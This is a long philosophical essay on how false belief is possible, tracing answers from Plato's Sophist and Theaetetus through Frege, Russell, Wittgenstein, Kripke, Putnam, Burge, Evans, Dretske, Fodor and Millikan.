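The other two rules both give the right verdicts, so the example can't decide between them. "Incompatible with at least one" has some appeal because it matches how we find things out. We see Theaetetus on a bench and conclude that he isn't flying. But Crivelli rejects it as a reading of Plato, because the Greek word that means "different" everywhere else in the dialogue would have to mean "incompatible" here. There is also a philosophical objection. Two attributes are incompatible when nothing can have both, so the rule uses a "not" of its own, and a stronger one than the "not" it was supposed to explain. (A compromise requires the attribute to differ from one that Theaetetus has and to belong to the same range of mutually exclusive attributes. Crivelli objects that the *Sophist* never explicitly mentions such ranges.)

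Crivelli therefore settles on "different from all", which scholars call the Oxford interpretation:

"a is F" is false just if, for every attribute G that a has, F is different from G.

Critics complain that nobody could use this rule, since Theaetetus may have infinitely many attributes and we would have to check them all. Crivelli thinks they have confused what falsehood is with how we detect it, and he seems right. A more worrying complaint is that the rule is empty, because "different from all of Theaetetus's attributes" just means "not one of them". It might well be empty as a definition of "not" for someone who didn't know the word. But the sophist's argument depended on moving from "is not" to "doesn't exist", and no one is tempted to move from "is different from" to "doesn't exist".

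A false statement that contains a "not" can mention an attribute that its subject has. Someone who says "Theaetetus is not sitting", for example, speaks falsely because Theaetetus is sitting. Plato allows for this earlier in the dialogue, when the Visitor also counts a statement as false if it says that things which are, are not. Crivelli thinks that this is Plato's preferred account of such statements. He also finds a fallback in the text, on which not-sitting is itself an attribute, that of being different from everything that sits, and the speaker wrongly ascribes it to Theaetetus.

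The Visitor reuses the description of thinking as silent speech, which in the *Theaetetus* had supported an argument that error was impossible. From it he concludes that if there are false statements, there can be false beliefs.

This view handles Anna's case quite well. She tells herself that the man by the ticket machines is Paul, and being Paul is different from everything that is true of that man. It is less clear whether Plato meant to cover mistakes of identity. His summary mentions saying different things "as the same", and Crivelli takes this to be about false definitions, in which someone identifies one kind with another. That reading depends on changing "about you" to "about something" in the Greek, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Plato's Account of Falsehood* calls the change rather bold because no manuscript has it.

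Crivelli also concedes that the account covers only statements that say something of something. "It is raining" has a verb but no obvious subject. In "if it is day, it is light", the speaker asserts neither that it is day nor that it is light, and it's hard to see what he is saying of what.

### Frege's argument that there are false thoughts

Philosophers in the early twentieth century met the problem in a slightly different form. When a belief is true, what the person believes seems to be a fact. When it is false, there is no such fact, yet the person surely believes something.

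Gottlob Frege's answer, in his essay "Negation" (1918–19), is that what the person believes is a thought, and that a thought can exist and be false. By a "thought" he means a proposition, which two people can share, and not an episode in somebody's mind. Frege's main argument is about questions, and it works with the guess that 91 is prime:

1. "Is 91 prime?" expresses a thought and asks whether it is true.
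2. Someone can understand the question without knowing the answer. Otherwise there would be no point in asking it.
3. Suppose that only true thoughts exist. Then the question expresses a thought only if 91 is prime.
4. In that case, anyone who saw that the question made sense could conclude that 91 is prime, and if 91 isn't prime, the question was never a question at all.
5. But 91 isn't prime, and the question makes perfectly good sense.
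6. Therefore there are false thoughts.

Frege adds that we need false thoughts as parts of true ones. "If 91 is prime, then 7 does not divide it" is true, and a mathematician can use it to prove that 91 is not prime. She couldn't use it if the words after "if" expressed nothing. The conclusion, "91 is not prime", also contains the false thought that 91 is prime. Frege's account easily handles these cases, which the Visitor's account struggles with.

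Bostock replies to Plato that people believe propositions, not facts. This reply requires that there be false propositions, which say something untrue of a real thing. It lets Socrates keep his claim that anyone who makes a judgment judges some one thing that is.

Frege's argument seems very strong. It shows that what a sentence expresses can't depend on whether the sentence is true. But Frege's further claim that thoughts exist independently of anyone who thinks them, in a realm that is neither physical nor mental, doesn't follow from the argument about questions. Crivelli guesses that Plato would have disliked this claim because it implies that there were falsehoods before there were minds to make mistakes.

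### Russell's alternative

In a 1910 essay in *Philosophical Essays*, Russell objects to the view that every judgement has a single object, such as "that Charles I died in his bed". He finds it hard to believe in such an object, though he admits that this isn't decisive. His more serious objections are that the world would contain "objective falsehoods", and that the difference between truth and falsehood would become a mystery, because nobody could say what made true objects different from false ones. We ordinarily think that a judgement is true because something outside it corresponds to it, and that nothing of the sort corresponds to a false one.

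Russell denies that true judgements have single objects and false ones have none. If they did, true and false judgements would differ in their own nature, and we could tell that Charles I died on the scaffold just by examining our judgement, without studying any history.

So he gives up the single object for all judgements. His example in Russell's *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), is Othello's false belief that Desdemona loves Cassio. There is no such thing as Desdemona's love for Cassio, so Othello's belief can't be a relation to it. But Desdemona exists (in the play), and so do Cassio and loving. Russell proposes that believing is a relation that holds among several things at once:

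Believes(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio)

Relations with more than two terms are ordinary. Being between requires three, as when York is between London and Edinburgh, and jealousy requires three people. Russell says that Othello's believing is a single relation joining Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio, not a relation that Othello has to each of the other three separately.

On Russell's view, Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio is true if Desdemona, loving and Cassio also form a unit without Othello, that is, if there is such a thing as Desdemona's love for Cassio. Otherwise it is false. This is close to Plato's answer, and Crivelli notes a resemblance between Russell's view and his own reading of the *Sophist*, in which saying is a relation among a speaker, an action and an object. Both theories break the thing believed into parts that exist whether or not the belief is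 true.

### The order of the terms

Othello might instead have believed that Cassio loves Desdemona. That would be a different belief with the same four terms. If believing only brings the terms together, the theory can't distinguish the two beliefs.

Russell saw this problem and gave two answers. His first, in 1910, was that loving has a direction when it comes before the mind, so Othello thinks of it as going from Desdemona to Cassio. But loving in general doesn't go from one particular person to another. For it to go from Desdemona to Cassio seems to mean only that Desdemona loves Cassio, which she doesn't.

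In 1912 Russell gave the direction to believing instead. Believing arranges its objects in an order, and the belief is true if loving unites Desdemona and Cassio in the same order. This distinguishes the belief that Desdemona loves Cassio from the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona, but it doesn't explain which is which. Even if believing puts Desdemona first, that doesn't by itself make her the lover in Othello's belief rather than the beloved. Her place in believing and her place in loving belong to different relations, and something has to match them up. Loving can't do this within the belief, because there it is "a brick in the structure, not the cement", as Russell says, and doesn't relate anybody to anybody.

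### The exclusion of nonsense

Ludwig Wittgenstein, then Russell's student, made another objection. In notes from September 1913, which OUPblog quotes, he says that a correct theory of judgement must make it impossible to judge that "this table penholders the book". Nobody can believe this, because the words don't express anything to believe. But Russell's theory doesn't rule it out. If believing can relate a mind to Desdemona, loving and Cassio, it is hard to see why it couldn't relate a mind to a table, a penholder and a book.

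Wittgenstein had put the point more formally in a letter to Russell that June. He wrote that it must follow from "A judges that a is in the relation R to b", without any further premise, that either a is in that relation to b or it isn't. If Othello judges that Desdemona loves Cassio, then what he judges must be something that is either so or not so. On Russell's theory, Othello's belief consists only in his mind standing in a certain relation to three items. We would need a further premise that the items fit together, for instance that one of them is a relation and the others are things it could relate.

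Russell might have said that believing never holds among items that don't fit together, just as "between" never holds among a Tuesday and two colours. But presumably the table, the penholder and the book don't fit together because they can't combine into anything that could be the case. What a person can believe would then depend on what could be the case, whereas Russell had hoped to explain belief without any such thing as "that Desdemona loves Cassio" for Othello to be related to.

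The criticism badly shook Russell, according to McMaster University's *I am very sorry … that my objection to your theory of judgment*, and he never finished the book he was writing on the theory of knowledge. Scholars still disagree about exactly what the objection was. Some think it concerns which types of thing can occur in which positions, and others think it concerns what unites a proposition. Russell never explicitly discussed the nonsense problem, as *Wrinch nonsense and the multiple relation theory of judgment* points out, though the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch later proposed a solution on behalf of his theory.

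The two objections seem to have the same source. Russell split the object of belief into parts so that a belief could be false, but this left him with only a list. The man in Plato's aviary had a similar problem, since holding a bird in each hand doesn't amount to a thought. If the parts are joined so tightly that they form Desdemona's love for Cassio, the belief can't be false, but if they are joined too loosely, there is no belief. Russell's account needs a way of joining them that makes a claim without making it true.

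### Wittgenstein on thinking what is not the case

Wittgenstein's early answer was that a sentence is a kind of picture or model. In September 1914 he wrote in a notebook about a Paris court that had used dolls to represent a car accident. Suppose a witness puts the toy lorry to the left of the toy pram, when the real lorry was on the right. The model is wrong, but the toys stand for a real lorry and a real pram, and the arrangement of the toys is real too. The accident never happened the way the witness shows it, but it didn't have to for the model to represent it that way.

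This does better than Russell's list. The layout of the toys settles which vehicle was on the left. It also excludes some nonsense, because a toy lorry can take up only positions that a real lorry could. But that works because toys and vehicles are both in space. The *Tractatus* (1921) extends the idea by claiming that every sentence shares a "logical form" with what it represents, and it is much harder to say what logical form is.

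In the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in Cambridge in 1933–34, Wittgenstein asks, "How can one think what is not the case?" If I think that King's College is on fire when it isn't, the fact of its being on fire doesn't exist, so how can I think it? He compares this to asking how we can hang a thief who doesn't exist, and answers that we can't hang him but can look for him. The question puzzles us because we take "thinking that the college is on fire" to be like "hanging the thief", an action that needs its object to exist. Thinking is more like searching, where we can say what would count as success even if we never succeed.

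Wittgenstein returns to Plato's argument in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He quotes the exchange in which Theaetetus agrees that whoever thinks must think something, and something real, and he asks whether a painter must likewise paint something real. A painter has to produce a picture, but there need not be a real man who looks like it.

These comparisons effectively counter the idea that judging must be like seeing. They explain less about what a thought is made of, which Wittgenstein by then regarded as the wrong question. But like the theories of Plato and Russell, they assume from the start that there is a thing the thought is about.

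On this view, a false belief has to be about a real thing. That requirement is easily met in the *Sophist*, because Theaetetus is sitting there. The Visitor says "Theaetetus, with whom I am now talking, flies", and adds that if Theaetetus isn't the subject of the statement, it has none, which is impossible for a statement. In court, the witness can meet the requirement by saying "this is the lorry". Russell requires Othello to be conscious of Desdemona, of loving and of Cassio separately before he can believe anything about them, which raises Socrates' question of how well he has to know them. Frege's propositions don't avoid the requirement either, since Anna's belief is wrong about the man by the ticket machines only if the proposition she believes is about him.

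Wittgenstein raises the difficulty himself later in the *Blue Book*. He asks how you know that you are imagining King's College on fire and not a very similar building, since a mental picture of one would fit the other equally well. In the same way, everything Anna notices about the stranger by the ticket machines might also be true of his twin on the next platform, but she takes the stranger, not the twin, for Paul.

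## The view that a thing can be thought of without being fully known

Many philosophers reply to Plato that thinking about a thing takes much less knowledge than his argument requires. Anna, for example, can think about the stranger by the ticket machines, and not about his twin, even though she couldn't tell the two apart. These philosophers disagree about how much less knowledge it takes, and some think it may take hardly any.

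### What Russell and Evans require

In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell sets a very strict requirement: we can understand only propositions "composed wholly of constituents with which we are acquainted". We are acquainted with a thing when we are directly aware of it, without inferring that it is there or relying on any truths about it. A man looking at his table is acquainted with its colour, which he knows "perfectly and completely" as soon as he sees it. He isn't acquainted with the table itself, which he knows only as the cause of such appearances. Russell thinks we can be acquainted with what we sense or remember sensing, with our own thoughts and feelings, with general ideas such as whiteness, and probably with ourselves, but not with physical objects or other people's minds.

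So only Bismarck could make a judgement that contains Bismarck himself. Everyone else must think of him through a description, such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire". Strictly speaking, Othello must think of Desdemona this way too, since he is acquainted with how she looks and sounds but not with her. Russell's account of Othello's belief must therefore be a simplification.

Russell can use descriptions to avoid Plato's dilemma in ordinary cases. Anna thinks, roughly, that whoever is causing these appearances is the person she knows as Paul. She can be acquainted with everything in that thought, yet it is false because different men fit the two descriptions. But the stranger himself isn't part of the thought, so she is wrong about him only because he happens to fit one of her descriptions.

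In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans kept a weaker form of the principle, which requires a thinker to know which thing he is thinking of. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, explains that Evans took this to mean being able to distinguish the thing from everything else. A person might do this by perceiving it, by being able to recognise it, or by knowing a fact that is true of it alone. Anna passes this test without knowing who the man is, because she can see where he is standing and his twin is standing somewhere else.

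The test is harder to pass when the thing is out of sight. Suppose someone has seen two steel balls that look exactly alike, and now remembers only one of them. Evans denied that this person can think about the remembered ball if it doesn't occur to him to think of it as the source of his memory. Sainsbury gives the commonsense reply that the person's thoughts are about the ball he remembers, whether or not he reflects on where the memory comes from. In *Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing Sight of Objects*, Gersel says that Evans's view has few followers and argues that Evans never meant the principle to explain what determines which object a thought is about.

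### Russell's version of Plato's argument

McDowell's article "Identity Mistakes", from about 1970, connects Russell's views with the *Theaetetus*. The argument, as the *Summary of John McDowell's article 'Identity mistakes'* from a University of Vermont course presents it, goes roughly like this:

1. A name stands for its bearer and adds nothing else to what a sentence says.
2. So if "x is y" is true, it says no more than "x is x", and anyone who understands both names can see that it is true.
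3. Similarly, if "x is y" is false, anyone who understands both names can see that they have different bearers.
4. Nobody judges to be true what he is in a position to know is false.
5. Nobody can properly express a judgement in words he doesn't understand.
6. Therefore nobody falsely judges that x is y.

A speaker must understand a name to make the mistake here, but understanding it prevents the mistake. Knowing a thing raises the same problem in Socrates' argument.

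McDowell answers that "know" has two readings. Suppose a masked cyclist overtakes Anna every morning, and the cyclist is Paul. "Anna has met Paul" stays true if we replace "Paul" with "the cyclist", so logicians call the context transparent. "Anna knows that Paul is left-handed" may become false after the same replacement, so they call that context opaque. If knowing someone is like having met him, Anna knows both Paul and the cyclist and can think about each. It doesn't follow that she knows Paul is the cyclist, and she may well think they are two people. Similarly, she can know Paul and his brother without knowing which of them is coming towards her.

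McDowell also considers whether "know" in Plato's argument could mean "know all about". He rejects this reading because the argument would then rule out every false judgement, and he thinks Plato is discussing only mistakes of identity. Chappell denies that Plato's discussion is limited to such mistakes.

### One thing under two modes of presentation

Frege offers an explanation of how Anna can think of the same man twice without realizing that he is the same man. The three lines a, b and c that join the corners of a triangle to the midpoints of the opposite sides all meet at one point. "The point where a meets b" and "the point where b meets c" therefore refer to the same point, but a student who discovers this learns some geometry. In *On Sense and Reference* (1892), Frege concludes that an expression has a sense as well as a reference, and that the sense contains the mode of presentation,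 which is the way the expression presents the thing.

His best-known example is the planet Venus. People in the ancient world called it Hesperus when they saw it in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning, and for a long time they took it for two stars. Someone who thought that Hesperus was not Phosphorus was wrong about Venus. But he thought of it in two ways and didn't know that both were of the same planet, so he could make this mistake without believing that Venus was not Venus.

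According to the lecture notes *Frege's theory of sense*, two sentences differ in sense if a rational person who understands both could take an attitude, such as belief, to one but not to the other. "Twelve is twelve" and "the sum of five and seven is twelve" differ in this way because a child can understand both and doubt only the second. So "twelve" and "the sum of five and seven" have different senses, even though they refer to the same number.

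With modes of presentation, the man in the aviary can think of twelve without thinking of it as twelve, which he couldn't do with the birds alone. He thinks of it as "the sum of five and seven" and judges that it is eleven. His judgement is about twelve, because his description picks out that number, and it is false because twelve isn't eleven.

The man's hunt needs no earlier hunt to explain it, because he was looking for the sum of five and seven, which is twelve whether or not he knows it. Frege also has a reason to reject Socrates' restatement of the man's error as the thought that twelve is eleven. Frege holds that words in a report of what someone believes stand for their senses, so replacing "the sum of five and seven" with "twelve" reports a different belief.

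*On making mistakes in Plato* finds a similar view in the *Theaetetus* itself. It interprets the failure of the wax tablet and aviary models as showing that false judgement requires conceptual knowledge, which is different from awareness of the particular thing the judgement is about.

The regress would start again if people could mistake one mode of presentation for another, because we would need modes of presentation of modes of presentation. A Fregean can reply that this can't happen, since two modes count as different only if they could make a difference to a rational thinker. This reply seems fair, but it means that modes of presentation must be at least as fine-grained as people's confusions. The theory also only allows for the error about the sum, and doesn't answer Prokopaki's objection about people who know the sum and still get it wrong.

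### Gödel, water and arthritis

Frege still has to explain how a mode of presentation picks out its object. Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle about Belief*, notes that philosophers have generally understood Frege's senses as descriptions that the object uniquely fits. On that understanding, somebody can be wrong about most things concerning an object and still think about it, as long as his description is right. Externalists about reference think he can be wrong about the description too. They hold that what a word or thought is about depends on its causal and social history as well as on what the thinker knows.

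Saul Kripke had argued for this in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. A student who has heard the usual story believes that Gödel proved the theorem. If "Gödel" in her thoughts meant "whoever proved the theorem", she would be thinking about Schmidt, and her belief would be true. It could hardly be false, because whoever proved the theorem proved it. Kripke finds it obvious that she is thinking about Gödel and is wrong about him.

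Kripke explains this by a chain of communication. Somebody names a baby, other people pick up the name, and each of them intends to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. The student's "Gödel" refers to Gödel, not Schmidt, because such a chain links it to Gödel. (Whether text could connect a language model to things in the same way is disputed.) A chain also explains how people can use names without having an identifying description. Kripke points out that many people who have heard of Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann would describe each of them only as a leading physicist, but can still sensibly ask whether they are the same man.

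Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about substances in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same as H₂O. In 1750, when nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart, Oscar on Earth has a double on Twin Earth. Both men call what they drink "water" and would describe it in the same way. Yet Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, because each man and the people around him have always used the word for the liquid on their own planet. If we carried Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep, he would wake up, see a lake and think "that's water". He would be wrong, but he couldn't have worked that out from anything he knew about water.

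Tyler Burge's example, from 1979, concerns what a community means by a word:

1. A patient has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, for instance that he has it in his wrists and ankles. He now thinks that it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor.
2. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The patient accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh.
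3. Now imagine the same patient, with the same body and personal history, in a community where doctors and everyone else also use "arthritis" for a complaint that he could have in his thigh.
4. In that community, his word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and what he believes when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh" may be true.
5. So whether he has a false belief about arthritis depends partly on how other people use the word.

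The patient had been worrying about a disease, and he went to the doctor about his thigh. This counts against the obvious objection that he is wrong only about a word, though he probably does have a false belief about the word as well.

If the externalists are right, Plato's dilemma goes wrong at its first step. The student can think about Gödel without knowing him in any sense that would protect her from mistakes. A chain of other speakers connects her to him, and she needn't know anything about the chain.

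Evans accepted that a person who knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist can use the name to say something about Feynman, but he denied that such a person can think about him. Sainsbury doubts that saying and thinking differ in this way. Suppose a lecturer tells her students that David Hume was an eighteenth-century empiricist, and they write essays about him. On Evans's view, she would have to separate the essays that express thoughts about Hume from those that merely refer to him, and it is hard to imagine how she could.

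Evans had a better case, in which a man in a pub hears strangers discussing someone called Louis and asks, "What did Louis do then?" The strangers mean Louis XIII. Evans saw little point in saying that the man has one French king in mind and not another, since nothing the man is prepared to say or do relates to that king in particular. Sainsbury answers that the man is related to Louis XIII by using the name as the strangers do, whether or not he knows it. That seems right, though it means that thinking about Louis XIII requires very little of the man.

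### Pierre and Paderewski

Frege and the externalists explain how a rational person can be wrong about a thing. Kripke's puzzle is about what such a person believes. The puzzle depends on two principles that look harmless. The disquotational principle is that if a normal speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence, he believes what it means. The principle of translation is that if a sentence is true, so are its translations.

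Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears wonderful things about London and says "Londres est jolie", so he believes that London is pretty. Later he moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without ever translating between the two languages. He comes to say "London is not pretty", which suggests that he believes this as well. He still says "Londres est jolie", because it has never occurred to him that Londres is the city he lives in. Kripke asks whether Pierre believes that London is pretty, and goes through the possible answers:

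- If Pierre no longer believes it, he must have changed his mind since he left France, and he truthfully says that he hasn't.
- If he believes it and doesn't believe that London is not pretty, he differs from his neighbours, who say the same things in English on the same evidence. Suppose an electric shock wiped out his French and his memories of France. He would then be just like them, but losing memories can't have given him a new belief.
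- If he believes neither, both of these difficulties arise.
- If he believes both, he contradicts himself. But Pierre may be a brilliant logician, and no amount of logic would reveal his mistake. What he lacks is the information that the cities are the same.

Pierre can't even draw ordinary conclusions. Suppose that in France he had said only that if New York is pretty, so is London. Together with the belief he expresses in English, that London is not pretty, this implies that New York is not pretty. But from his own point of view, Pierre would be reasoning badly if he drew that conclusion.

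Pierre's two descriptions, one of an enchanting foreign city and one of the place where he lives, do not fully explain the puzzle. Kripke shows that it can arise even if Pierre has the same description for both names. He might know Londres as the capital of "Angleterre" and London as the capital of "England", and conclude that these are two countries. The puzzle also does not depend on translation. Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski, who is in fact the same man. Because Peter doubts that politicians are musical, he assumes that there were two men and assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent".

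A Fregean can explain why neither Pierre nor Peter is irrational by saying that Pierre has two modes of presentation of London and Peter has two of Paderewski, even if Pierre attaches the same description to both of his names and Peter has only one name. But these modes are then private to each thinker, and Kripke objects that the question was about London, not about the city under one of Pierre's ways of thinking of it. Externalism doesn't answer the question either. Chains of communication connect both of Pierre's names to London, which explains why he is wrong about London and not some other place. But if both names refer to the same city, it is harder to see how he can avoid contradicting himself.

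According to Foster, in *A Puzzle about Kripke's Puzzle*, Nathan Salmon holds that a name contributes only its bearer to the proposition that a sentence expresses. Salmon accepts that Pierre has contradictory beliefs about whether London is pretty, but denies that he is irrational, because Pierre grasps the same proposition in two ways without recognising that it is the same. A drawback of this view is that a report of what a person believes is a weaker guide than we thought to how they will reason. Salmon also needs ways of grasping a proposition to explain much of what Frege explained with senses.

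Other replies find fault with the question. Kent Bach, in a 1997 paper, uses the Paderewski case to dispute the assumption that the words after "believes that" specify exactly what someone believes. If he is right, "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" may be true but omit something needed to tell his two beliefs apart. Yamaguchi (山口, 2012), in *クリプキの「信念のパズル」に対する批判* ("A criticism of Kripke's 'puzzle about belief'"), argues that the puzzle relies on a tendentious idea of what is "normal" for a speaker. Pierre uses "Londres" just as other French people do and "London" just as his neighbours do, which weighs against this objection, although he hardly seems a normal user of both names.

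In *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, McGinn denies that names or belief are essential to the puzzle, because Pierre could have formed his two opinions by visiting London twice without realising it was the same city. If so, a better theory of names wouldn't be enough to solve it. Bach's reply seems the most promising, since everyone agrees on what Pierre would say, what he would do and which city he is wrong about. They disagree over whether a single English sentence can sum this up.

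### How wrong a thought can be

If senses are descriptions, the description through which someone thinks of a thing has to be true of it, but everything else they believe about it can be false. Some philosophers loosen this by using a long list of properties, most of which have to be true of the thing. Evans's test doesn't depend on how many of the person's beliefs are false. A man who can see a shape in the fog may take a bush for a bear and still be thinking about the bush. But if he has several true beliefs that fit two steel balls equally well, he may not be thinking about either ball.

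Externalists allow the most error, but not unlimited error. Burge's patient knows a good deal about arthritis and accepts correction from his doctor. Burge agrees that some mistakes are too large for us to interpret the speaker's words in their usual sense. If an otherwise competent speaker thought that "orangutan" was the word for a fruit drink, we would hesitate to say that he believed he had been drinking orangutans for breakfast.

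A mistake can also give a name a new object. Evans's example, which Sainsbury discusses, is "Madagascar". Marco Polo learned the name from people who used it for a place on the African mainland, and he applied it to the island by mistake. He presumably meant to use it as they did. If that intention were always enough to preserve what a name refers to, people today who say that Madagascar is an island would be saying something false about a place on the mainland. Sainsbury replies that Marco Polo tried to join an existing practice and failed, and so started a new name that sounded like the old one. This protects Kripke's theory but leaves open when a speaker has a false belief about the old object and when he has begun to talk about a new one.

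Evans suggested in an early paper that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it. The information can be mostly false, as long as most of it comes from the right thing. Suppose Anna tells her sister that evening, "Paul has grown a beard." The beard was the stranger's, but nearly everything else she associates with the name comes from Paul, so she has a false belief about Paul. If the stranger had quietly taken Paul's place twenty years ago, it would be much less clear which of them she was wrong about.

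## The view that a state is false when it fails at its function

Externalists hold that causes help to fix what a thought is about. In the 1970s and 1980s, several philosophers tried to show that causes fix a thought's whole content. They wanted to explain, without appealing to anything that already has content, how a physical state can have it. Their simplest idea was that a state represents whatever causes it.

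Anna's case shows the problem with this idea. If some state in her head represents Paul because Paul causes it, then once the stranger by the ticket machines has caused it too, it represents Paul or the stranger. The man in front of her is one of the two, so she is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Once paper has caused the cat-state, paper is among the things the state represents, so taking the paper for a cat counts as correct. The idea is a physical version of Plato's comparison of judging with seeing, because a state that simply registers its cause can't register the wrong one.

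### Information that is never false

Fred Dretske worked out the idea most carefully in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Leaving aside what the receiver already knows, his condition is:

A signal r carries the information that s is F only if the probability that s is F, given r, is 1.

The probability is relative to stable background circumstances, which Dretske calls channel conditions. In his example, only visitors ring the doorbells in a certain neighbourhood, so a ringing bell carries the information that somebody is at the door. Then people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels ring them. A ringing bell then no longer carries that information, even when there is a visitor.

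It follows that there is no false information:

1. Suppose a ringing bell carries the information that somebody is at the door, and nobody is.
2. By Dretske's condition, whenever the bell rings in these circumstances, somebody is at the door.
3. The bell is ringing, so somebody is at the door, which contradicts the first step.
4. Therefore a bell that rings with nobody at the door never carried that information.

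Measles spots work the same way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles. If something else caused them, they never meant measles, even if a doctor thought they did. The sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same whether or not she is ill. A belief also keeps its meaning whether it is true or false, so a theory that starts from information has to add something to explain belief.

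### Eighty flies and twenty pellets

A frog will shoot out its tongue at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. Suppose that a detector in its visual system fires 100 times in an afternoon, 80 times at flies and 20 times at lead pellets that an experimenter rolls past. Then:

P(fly | firing) = 80/100 = 0.8

P(fly or pellet | firing) = 100/100 = 1

By Dretske's condition, the firing carries the information that there is a fly or a pellet, but not that there is a fly. The detector made no errors that afternoon if the firing's content is "fly or pellet", and 20 if it is "fly". The counts don't support the second description over the first, though most people would say that the pellets fooled the frog. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem in 1984.

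Lowering the threshold doesn't help. If a probability of 0.8 were enough, "fly" would qualify, but so would "fly or pellet", which can never be less probable than "fly". If the state's content were whichever candidate is most probable, it would expand to include everything that ever set the detector off, and the detector could not be wrong.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, adds that a state often doesn't represent what it correlates with most strongly. An animal may rely on a state that only slightly raises the probability that a predator is present, because missing one could be fatal. And a brain state usually correlates most strongly with other brain states. This is a further difficulty, since the theory has to explain why the detector's firing is about the fly and not about the reflected light or the pattern on the retina that come between them. Roche and Sober,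 in *Disjunction and Distality*, call solving both difficulties together "the hard problem" for theories that use only causes and probabilities.

An example in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) suggests where to look for the missing ingredient. One person wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, and another sees normally. The first reaches to the left for things on the right, and we would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where those things are. But the two people's internal states carry the same amount of information about the scene, and differ in how well that information guides their reaching.

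### Dretske on learning and function

Dretske's first solution was to require perfect correlation only while a creature is learning. Suppose a teacher shows a child nothing but dogs, close up and in good light, until dogs reliably produce a certain state in her. The state now means "dog", so if a fox produces it a week later, she is wrong about the fox.

Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning ends. His more damaging objection was that, even if there were, the lessons wouldn't settle what the child had learned. Suppose the lessons end on Friday and she sees her first fox on Saturday. If the fox had walked past on Thursday, it would have produced the same state. So we could equally say that by Friday she had learned to respond to dogs or foxes, in which case she is right on Saturday. Her teacher meant her to learn "dog", but the theory can't appeal to the teacher's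 intentions, because they already have content, which the theory was supposed to explain.

By 1986 Dretske relied on functions to explain how a state can be false. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. For example, a diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even when it can't secrete any. Similarly, a state whose function is to indicate flies can occur when there is no fly, and it is then false.

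Dretske tested this on ocean bacteria that live without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the mud, where there is little oxygen. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, they have misrepresented the way to safety, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Dretske concluded that this wasn't a clear case of error.

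Dretske's remedy was to require that a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearby signals could be what its state has the function of indicating. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, so there will eventually be a complete list of those signals. The requirement also seems to deny content to innate perception, and Dretske later kept the requirement only for content that explains behaviour.

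The strict condition on information causes trouble here too. A state can acquire the function of indicating flies only if it has indicated flies, and on Dretske's definition this requires a period without a single false alarm. It is hard to believe that any pond ever met this condition. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory.

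### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he first published in 1987, uses neither learning nor function. Foxes sometimes cause our dog-state, but they do so only because dogs cause it, and the reverse isn't true. In outline, a state means "dog" if:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, while dogs don't depend in this way on the other causes.
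3. This dependence holds at a given time, whatever the order in which the causal links arose.

The third condition is meant to rule out cases like Pavlov's bell. A dog comes to salivate at the bell because it already salivates at food, but salivating doesn't mean "food".

The theory fits Anna's mistake. If Paul no longer made her think of Paul, a stranger who resembled him wouldn't either. But if she got better glasses and the stranger no longer made her think of Paul, Paul still would. The theory seems to imply, however, that the frog isn't mistaken about the pellets. Flies set off its detector only because they are small, dark and moving, and the detector would still fire at such things if every fly turned white. So the firing should mean "small, dark, moving thing", which is true of the pellets.

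The same may be true of our thoughts about dogs. Dogs trigger these thoughts by how they look or sound, and if all dogs came to look different, the old look would still make us think of dogs. If dogs triggered the state through only one look, the state would mean "dog-look" rather than "dog". Since they trigger it through many looks and sounds, no single one is basic, but the link with dogs may not be basic either, in which case the theory gives the state no content at all.

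Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa also objected that a well-placed electrode could presumably produce the dog-state whether or not dogs could, which breaks the second condition. Another question, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is why foxes' ability to cause the state should depend on dogs' ability to cause it. The obvious answer, which seems true, is that the state means "dog" and we mistake foxes for dogs. Fodor can't use this answer because he uses the dependence to explain the meaning.

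### Millikan's consumers and Neander's causes

Ruth Millikan looks at what happens after the detector fires. In her 1984 theory, a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind survived. Hearts pump blood and also thump, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so a heart's function is to pump blood. Many of the other theorists share roughly this view of function, and philosophers call theories that derive content from function teleosemantic.

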